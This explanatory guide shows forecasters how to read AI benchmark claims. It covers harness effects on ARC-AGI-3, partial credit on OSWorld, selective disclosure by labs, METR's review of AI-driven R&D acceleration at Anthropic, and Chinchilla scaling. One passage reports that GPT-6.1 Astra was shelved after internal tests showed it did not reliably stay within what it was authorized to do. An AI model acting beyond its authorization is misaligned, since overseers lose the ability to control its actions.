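ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it. Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000, with the provider adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

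Retaining the reasoning mattered more than increasing the reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best standard result.

Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that the outlet made the same comparison in its launch coverage. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%.

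OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard harness makes its models look worse than they are. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long game, so the model kept having to work out the game again. With retained reasoning and summaries of earlier play, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

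This argument is good for judging what customers can get from the model, but weaker for comparing developers, because each could use a harness designed around its own model. ARC Prize now reports both results for this reason. The choice of harness makes little difference to the measured progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, as long as the forecaster uses the same one for both models. The standard harness gives a gain of 55 points. OpenAI's settings give about 62, though that comparison is rougher because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from the semi-private ones. Comparing Sol's score on the standard harness with Astra's under OpenAI's settings gives a gain of 92.

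A good harness may also raise an older model's score to nearly 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose listed score was 30.16%, and The Next Web reports a similar result with a harness from Nvidia. Both claims are about the makers' own software, and the comparison is fair only if the games were the same. If the claims hold up, a model released six weeks before Astra could get a near-perfect score with the right harness, and much of the excitement over the 99.9% should have gone to the harness.

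The standard harness is also more informative than the adapter when adapter scores are near 100%. In the ARC Prize results reported in thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, 7.6 points above GPT-6 Astra, and 100% with the adapter. The adapter score could hardly have risen however much the model had improved, although the cost of the run fell to about $4,100.

### Partial credit on OSWorld

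The same improvement can look small or large depending on how a benchmark gives credit. Suppose a computer task has five steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the benchmark gives credit for each step, the model scores 90%. If every step has to be right, it scores 0.9⁵, or 59%. Raising the reliability of each step to 95% adds 5 points to the first score and 18 to the second.

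OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, is an example of how hard this can make comparisons. OpenAI's launch table, which the software company Vellum reproduced, gives GPT-6 Astra 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. Two months later Anthropic, a competitor, listed GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%, about 7 points higher, but on OSWorld 2.1, with an offline set of tasks and partial credit. Any of these differences could have raised the score, and the two tables don't show how much each contributed.

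All-or-nothing scores better reflect how much work an employer could delegate, because somebody has to find and finish the tasks that the model left incomplete. Partial scores are useful earlier, when models complete almost no tasks but are getting further through them. A forecaster can follow either series but shouldn't join them into one trend.

### The launches of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a table in which it led most rows. Some of those rows are weaker evidence than they seem. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, each laboratory's score comes from a different set of tasks, so readers can't use the row to rank the laboratories. The robotics score rose from 27.6% for Fable 5.1 to 64.9% for Fable 5.2, one of the largest gains in the table, but Anthropic ran that test internally. The FrontierCode 2.0 row compares Fable 5.2 at its "xhigh" effort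 setting with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium, although Carbon has a high setting. That comparison may be fairer than it looks, because more effort doesn't always help. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did slightly better at high than at max with the ARC-AGI-3 adapter.

The table also has rows in which Fable 5.2 came second. Carbon beat it by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher preference rating for its work on AA-Briefcase. PYMNTS reported that within four days Artificial Analysis had placed Fable 5.2 first on its index, with a score of 65. This supports Anthropic's general claim but doesn't confirm the robotics result.

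OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's table could only compare Fable with the older GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's charts plotted scores against cost. According to thezvi, the best Claude scores in most of these charts were similar to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reached any given score far more cheaply. The newsletter also says that OpenAI selected the charts to give this impression, and that one chart showed Fable 5.2 at maximum effort for no apparent reason, which made it look extremely expensive.

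Independent results were consistent with similar peak scores. Artificial Analysis still had Fable 5.2 ahead at maximum effort, but the leading models tied at 62 at xhigh effort. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Readers need the actual ECI score, not just the fact that the models tied, to tell whether either was ahead of the trend.

All of these charts left out some of what users disliked. At Every, a company with a 30-person team that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested GPT-6.2 Astra went back to it. The team complained about its writing and said it stopped too early on large coding jobs. Other users in the same issue of thezvi praised it for hard mathematics. One company's opinion is weak evidence about capability, but stopping early is relevant to any forecast that depends on AI systems finishing long projects by themselves.

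### When outside tests agree or come out higher

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a good reason not to discount every developer's figures by a fixed amount, even after o3 and Llama 4. Anthropic claimed the best results on nearly all the benchmarks it tested, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. In July Artificial Analysis introduced six indices for fields such as law, medicine and engineering. Fable 5 led all six, as well as Artificial Analysis's two existing indices for coding and agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* adds that it was first in Arena's text, coding and agent rankings on 7 July. The new indices are particularly good evidence because they appeared after the model, which made it harder for Anthropic to prepare for them.

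An outside score can also be much higher. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Astra at 41.4% on AutomationBench, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 69% on its own implementation of the benchmark. Because the implementations differ, the higher score doesn't mean that 41.4% is an understatement, but it shows that scores on two tests with nearly the same name can differ by about 28 points.

Sometimes you can compare only the direction of a change. On OpenAI's internal test, the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, while on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test it fell from 92% to 51%. The rates are so far apart that the two tests must define hallucination differently, but both support the claim that Astra hallucinates less.

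Independent evaluators can also disagree. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ECI, it scored about six points higher than Sol, equivalent to roughly five months of progress on the trend. The two indexes combine different tests and weight them differently. A forecaster who had waited for only one of them would have concluded either that OpenAI had made no overall progress since July or that it had made a great deal.

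Estimating a standard discount would require comparing developers' scores with independent ones across many releases, and no one appears to have done this systematically. *The Leaderboard Illusion* covers only one leaderboard. The cases below are a handful that attracted attention, so their average would mean little, but they include independent scores both above and below the developers' own.

| Model and test | Figure a developer published | Figure from another body | Ratio | What differed |
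|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% | 0.4 | Model version; probably compute and problems |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 76% (preview) | 53% (released, medium effort) | 0.7 | Model version, compute, training data |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | 0.6 | Harness |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 72.6% | 79.5% | 1.1 | Edition, tasks, perhaps marking |
| GPT-6 Astra, AutomationBench | 41.4% | 69% | 1.7 | Implementation |

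A forecaster does better by identifying the cause of each gap between a launch-day score and a later independent one. If the harness differs, the forecaster can look for the predecessor's score with the same harness. If the developer tested an unreleased version, the score is evidence of what the laboratory can build but may be weak evidence of what customers can use. If the model may have seen the problems in training, only a test on new problems will help.

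### A checklist for the first two weeks

On launch day:

- Save a dated copy of the announcement, since the figures may change within hours.
- Read the footnotes for the model version, effort level, harness, number of attempts, problem set and marking rule. Where they are silent, treat the figure as a best case.
- Compare each score with the predecessor's under the same conditions, and ignore the row if no such score exists.
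- Look for benchmarks that the developer featured at its previous launch and has now dropped.
- Treat gaps of two or three points as ties.

Then wait for outside results. In the cases above, most arrived within two weeks of release:

| Source | What it adds | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | The same test with a standard harness and a provider's | Same day for GPT-6 Astra; 6 days for o3 |
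| Epoch AI | FrontierMath and the ECI | 2 days for o3 on FrontierMath; at most 10 days for GPT-6.2 Astra on the ECI |
| Artificial Analysis | Many tests that one body runs on all models | At most 4 days for Fable 5.2; 6 days for detailed GPT-6 Astra results |

Evaluators can publish results on launch day only if the developer gives them early access. They also finish testing different models at different times, so a new model may lead only because its competitors haven't been tested yet. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* warned that Artificial Analysis hadn't finished testing OpenAI's Codex 5.3, which seemed likely to take the lead in coding.

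The wait for independent results should start on the date when outsiders can use the model. For o3, the FrontierMath check came two days after release but about four months after the claim. If a laboratory never releases a model, an independent check may never come.

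## Allow for what laboratories publish and what they withhold

Forecasters see only the training runs that laboratories disclose or that leak. To use that sample well, they have to estimate what is missing.

### How a training run becomes public

A run has to finish before there is anything to announce. Developers abandon or restart some runs, and outsiders seldom hear about it.

The developer may then hold back a finished model because serving it would cost too much, because it is dangerous, or because it is worth more as a tool for the developer's own researchers. Companies differ in what they release, which distorts comparisons between them. The chart of time horizons in CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* covers only public models, and CivAI says OpenAI is more willing than Anthropic or Google to release models that spend a long time on inference. CivAI therefore considers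 OpenAI's apparent dominance of the chart misleading.

A developer that does release a model also chooses which results to publish. Failures mostly become public through leaks. A costly run that disappoints is news, as OpenAI's Orion was in 2024, while few reporters would cover one that went to plan. Announcements therefore include too many successes, and although leaks are biased the other way, there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

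### Motives for talking and for keeping quiet

AI companies that are raising money have a reason to publicise good news, because investors will pay more for a company whose models improve quickly. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market in November 2026, in what could be the largest share offering ever. Customers also like to hear about progress. But explaining how a model got better would help rivals catch up, so companies tend to advertise their results without disclosing their methods.

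A company that sells shares to the American public is liable for material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, called an S-1, which discourages it from making things up. The same liability encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, because it is harder to sue them over a risk they warned about. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's S-1, which warned that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic thought the threshold was close, but not of whether the company had already met it.

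Anthropic also has a reason to understate its progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the company reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely. If those safeguards aren't ready, it would prefer to find that it hasn't reached the threshold. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that it hadn't. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

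The previous report, from February, had been worse. METR found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since.

The debate about slowing AI development gives company leaders another reason to favor particular findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow its pace, and evidence that progress is speeding up helps his case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed a slowdown. He would gain from evidence of the opposite.

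The newsletter thezvi asks why so many people were surprised in November when METR found that Anthropic had sped up, even though people inside the laboratories had been saying so for months. One answer is that outsiders had good reason to discount what insiders said. A company that benefits from claiming fast progress is likely to claim it whether or not it is true, so the claim is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same claim is stronger evidence when it comes from an organization with less to gain.

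### What silence is worth

A made-up example shows how to allow for selective announcements. Suppose a laboratory carries out 200 large training runs and half of them turn out well. It announces 90% of the good runs and 30% of the poor ones:

| | Good runs | Poor runs | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Not announced | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |

An announcement raises the chance that a run was good from 50% to 75%, and silence lowers it from 50% to 12.5%. Silence is the stronger evidence because it is seven times as likely after a bad run as after a good one (70% versus 10%), while an announcement is only three times as likely after a good run as after a bad one.

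The two updated probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the forecaster's original 50%. The laboratory announces 60% of its runs, and 60% × 75% + 40% × 12.5% = 50%. Someone who shortens their timeline a little after every impressive announcement, and never lengthens it when none comes, will drift towards short timelines whatever the laboratories are doing.

Outsiders often don't know whether a run has finished, though, and this weakens the evidence from silence a great deal. Let f be the chance that the laboratory has finished the run and had time to announce it, and suppose that f is the same for good and poor runs. Then

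P(good | silence) = (1 − 0.9f) / (2 − 1.2f)

| Chance that the run has finished (f) | Chance of a good run after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 20% | 47% |

The probability after an announcement is still 75%, because f cancels out. But even a one-in-five chance that the run is unfinished raises the probability after silence from 12.5% to 27%. Silence is weak evidence early in a run and becomes stronger as the months pass, so a forecaster who wants to use it needs a rough idea of when the run began and how long such runs take. The assumption that f is the same for both kinds of run may also be wrong. If developers spend extra months trying to rescue poor runs, a long silence is stronger evidence of a poor run than the table suggests.

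### A model that existed but didn't come out

A laboratory may also withhold a model because it is good. If the laboratory in the example announced only 60% of its good runs and withheld the rest for internal use or safety reasons, the chance that a run was good when the laboratory announced nothing would be 36% instead of 12.5%, even if every run had finished.

For example, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. The model existed and the reported problem was with controlling it, but someone who knew only that October had passed without the release might have suspected a failed training run.

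Readers can infer little from the shelving about exactly how capable GPT-6.1 Astra was, because safety is a more flattering reason for a delay than weak scores, and outsiders couldn't check the reason. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out only about seven weeks after the report and matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, so whatever went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could still build strong models.

Delays like this can distort a trend line as well as a single forecast if their length changes. If laboratories always released their models four months after finishing them, public scores would rise as fast as internal ones, only later. But suppose internal scores rise by 20 points over a year while the delay grows from two months to five. In that year the public would see only nine months of internal progress, or 15 points, and might conclude that the laboratories had slowed down. When laboratories shorten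 their delays, the public trend looks too steep.

### What developers disclose about the models they release

Even a release leaves out much of what a forecaster needs. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had changed many of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

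Companies were least open about their training data, their training compute and the use of their models after launch. Training compute matters most for timelines, because without it a forecaster can't tell how much of an improvement came from a bigger training run. OpenAI made a rare exception to this secrecy when it published pretraining losses in November 2026. The index also grades companies on their released flagship models, so a forecaster couldn't learn from a high score what models a company hasn't released.

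### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR saw much more data than a public index can include. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined internal data at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. According to METR's account, which thezvi quotes at length, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys and internal forecasts. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic judged the information too sensitive to share.

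The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. A technical summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link it to Epoch's public scores, so the two scales aren't directly comparable. The two indexes probably also test different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference, but his best guess is that AECI has more coding and agent tasks, while hard mathematics has more influence on Epoch's index.

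Analysts measure acceleration on an index like this by fitting one straight line to the scores up to some date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. With October 2025 as the dividing date, METR's ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at its old rate, in one year.

METR's staff thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval and better to use in a forecast, because the interval covers noise in the scores but not doubts about whether AECI measures the right thing. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis, and fell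 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute each year, but it had also done so before October 2025. METR guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it called the 80% figure very uncertain.

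Employees themselves gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, putting their speed-up from the newest internal model at about 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

### Reading a redacted report

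METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The public therefore got METR's opinion more or less intact, but not the evidence needed to check it. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own team was uncertain how to fit it together.

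Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The redactions are little evidence that Anthropic's progress was dramatic, because it would have wanted to hide its data on algorithmic efficiency almost as much if progress had been ordinary.

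There are real reasons to be cautious about METR's judgement, but none of them gives it much reason to exaggerate the acceleration. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. Bot Mutiny adds that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

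The choice of company is a bigger problem for anyone forecasting the whole industry. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic began the process because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A laboratory that didn't expect this might never have invited METR, so forecasters can't assume that Anthropic's result holds for other companies. Deep access to several companies at once would provide better evidence, and it is possible on a smaller scale. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for an earlier study of risks from AI agents. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

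### What the unreleased models added

METR's data included three recent models that the public hadn't seen, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. According to Rodriguez, all three were better than any public model.

With only public models to go on, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April and otherwise kept its old pace. thezvi had doubted this argument but thought it defensible, and now thinks the internal models rule it out. A jump and a steeper slope can look the same for a few months, because both put the next model or two above the old line. The difference shows in later scores, which run parallel to the old line after a jump but rise further and further above it on a steeper slope.

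The extra models changed the estimate less than this might suggest. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times, according to thezvi, and didn't claim a sustained doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR says its own estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. All three figures are within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and share most of their data, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 isn't good evidence that Anthropic was accelerating further between September and November. The interval also includes values on both sides of 2, so it can't settle whether the company had passed that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks it had.

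dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and the gaps in score are only 1.6 or 1.7 points. On the new trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. If dprkay is right that these are versions of the same pretrained models, Anthropic's internal lead was sometimes quite small. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data well.

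The choice of fit affects the forecast, because a one-time jump doesn't add to the next year's gain. METR's fit gives a slope of 29 points a year, 1.9 times the old one, which implies an old slope of about 15. The next year would bring roughly 29 points on METR's fit, 25 on dprkay's, and 21 if the new slope were only 1.4 times the old one, the acceleration METR found across all developers. All three are well above 15, so there is a case for some acceleration at Anthropic whichever fit is used.

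### Did Anthropic only catch up?

The strongest sceptical reply is that the acceleration was real but may have had a different cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, responds to METR's report by looking at each laboratory separately on the ordinary ECI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, even when only public models are counted. On this reading, Anthropic sped up later because it adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning later, and AI assistance may have contributed little. Growth in the industry's best score never sped up a second time, which fits Epoch's finding of a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

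METR can accept part of this, since it also thinks other causes mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't have sustained it for so long. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and it began when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. So persistence alone is weak evidence for METR's 80%. METR may have had a better argument in the material Anthropic redacted, but outsiders can't give much weight to an argument they haven't seen.

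Later data could separate the two explanations. If reinforcement learning arrived late, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new slope. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the slope should keep increasing. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, mentions signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. That favours METR's explanation, but METR doesn't identify the rates there.

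Both sides are also arguing about benchmark tasks with clear right answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon predicted. OpenAI had little to gain from publishing such an unimpressive trend, which makes the data more credible. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has released less, so outsiders can't yet tell whether its real work sped up as much as its benchmark scores did. METR's later study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), can't fill that gap because it covers only public models.

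## Read a large pretraining run that disappoints

A mediocre model from an expensive training run may mean that scaling has stopped working, but only if the model improved less than expected for the extra compute. For pretraining, a formula gives the expected gain, which is smaller than most people would guess.

### What ten times the compute should buy

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

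L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text, and it shrinks as D grows. This is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its findings.

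The fitted constants are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. For Chinchilla itself they give

L = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921 (with rounding)

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer has ten times as much and divides the increase equally, the network and the body of text each grow by √10, or about 3.2 times. Then

L = 1.693 + 0.058 + 0.102 = 1.854

The reducible part of the loss has fallen 30%, from 0.227 to 0.160, but the total loss has fallen only 3.5%. The model used to be as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 6.8 equally likely ones, and that number is now 6.4. Another tenfold increase in compute would remove about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, which is a smaller absolute improvement. A developer that uses ten times as much compute and gets a slightly better predictor may therefore have got exactly the improvement the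 formula predicts.

The formula's constants are rough. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early. In their own fit, to data they reconstructed from a chart, the tenfold increase cuts the reducible part of the loss by 34% and the total by 2.7%. Their fit also raises E, the estimated floor, to 1.82. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.12, almost twice the gain from the tenfold increase, so the formula can't show how close current models are to the limit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further a run is from those used to fit it. GPT-4 used about 40 times Chinchilla's compute. Extrapolating the original constants that far gives a fall in loss of only about 2% for a tenfold increase over GPT-4.

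### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot or very little

Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If the model is given "I really like" and the actual next word is "chocolate", the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The loss for the test text is the average over all its tokens.

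Loss is an average, so very different improvements can lower it by the same amount. The fall of 0.067 above could come from raising the probability of every correct token by 7%, or from raising that of one token in 50 from 3% to 87% and leaving the rest unchanged. If those rare tokens were the steps on which a proof or a program depends, the second model would be far more capable than the first.

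The same difference in loss can produce a large or small difference in benchmark scores. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and saw nearly five times as much text. The formula puts its loss 2.4% below Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. On a test that both models nearly always failed, the same fall in loss might have made no visible difference.

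Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without reducing loss at all. Loss also leaves out the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the formula's split between size and data is optimal only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller network on far more text than the formula recommends, because the result is cheaper to run. The model with the lowest loss may therefore be a poor product.

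Developers still rely on loss. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's team distrusted public benchmarks because their questions often appear in training data. It preferred to measure loss on internal data it had kept out of the training set, such as the company's own code. A lab can therefore consider a run successful even if customers doubt it was worth the money.

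### From Orion to GPT-4.5

In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters anonymously that their next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarises the reports. OpenAI's model, codenamed Orion, matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but by the end it had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. High-quality text was getting harder to find, and employees said synthetic data (text written by other models) had made Orion too similar to its predecessors.

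The scaling law predicts a much smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and GPT-4 about 2.5 × 10²⁵, roughly 80 times as many. Orion probably used ten times as many as GPT-4. If each tenfold increase removes 30% of the reducible loss, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 removes about half of it. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of the remaining half, or 15% of the original amount, so the second gain should be less than a third of the first. Orion's early progress also fits the scaling law, since a quarter of its run was already 2.5 times GPT-4's compute.

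This doesn't show that Orion was on trend. The employees may have known their companies' own projections, and "short of expectations" may have meant short of those.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. The announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), called it the company's largest and best model for chat but didn't give its size. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* infers about ten times the compute from a remark in the announcement about what each new order of magnitude brings. It lists the price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. According to tmychow, OpenAI's small reasoning model, o3-mini, was about 50 times cheaper.

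The announcement compared all three models:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort where stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
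| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, by a wide margin on factual knowledge and mathematics. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o also differed in their later training. Compared with o3-mini, a reasoning model, GPT-4.5 scored far higher on factual knowledge and much lower on mathematics. The coding results were split, so the reasoning model wasn't always better even in programming.

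OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card for GPT-4.5 that it was "not a frontier model" and that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. METR put its time horizon at about 30 minutes and found that it performed between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI later deleted "not a frontier model", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*.

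GPT-4.5's price was hard to justify next to its competitors. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model without a full reasoning stage, beat GPT-4.5 on all three benchmarks that both were tested on, and GPT-4.5's output cost at least 150 times as much. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) noted that GPT-4.5 also trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at programming.

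OpenAI had emphasised qualities that benchmarks miss, such as writing and tact, but the evidence for those was mixed. Its own testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of query. The researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a blind public poll with five pairs of answers. Most voters preferred the older GPT-4 in four of them, and GPT-4.5's average share was 41%. Five prompts is a tiny sample, and Karpathy liked the new model's writing, but ten times the compute had not produced answers that ordinary readers reliably preferred.

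At launch, OpenAI was short of chips and unsure whether it would keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers long term. About six weeks later, it announced that it would deprecate the model.

### Was GPT-4.5 below the trend?

In The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company projects each model's performance from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 had followed the pattern. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders couldn't see the projections.

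tmychow tried an outside check. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so their methods were probably similar and the main difference was compute. Extending the relationship between their compute and their benchmark scores to GPT-4.5's estimated compute gave results at or slightly below what GPT-4.5 achieved. The weakness is that OpenAI's later training was different from Meta's. A commenter on the post pointed out that post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the tests of interest, which could hide a shortfall in the base model.

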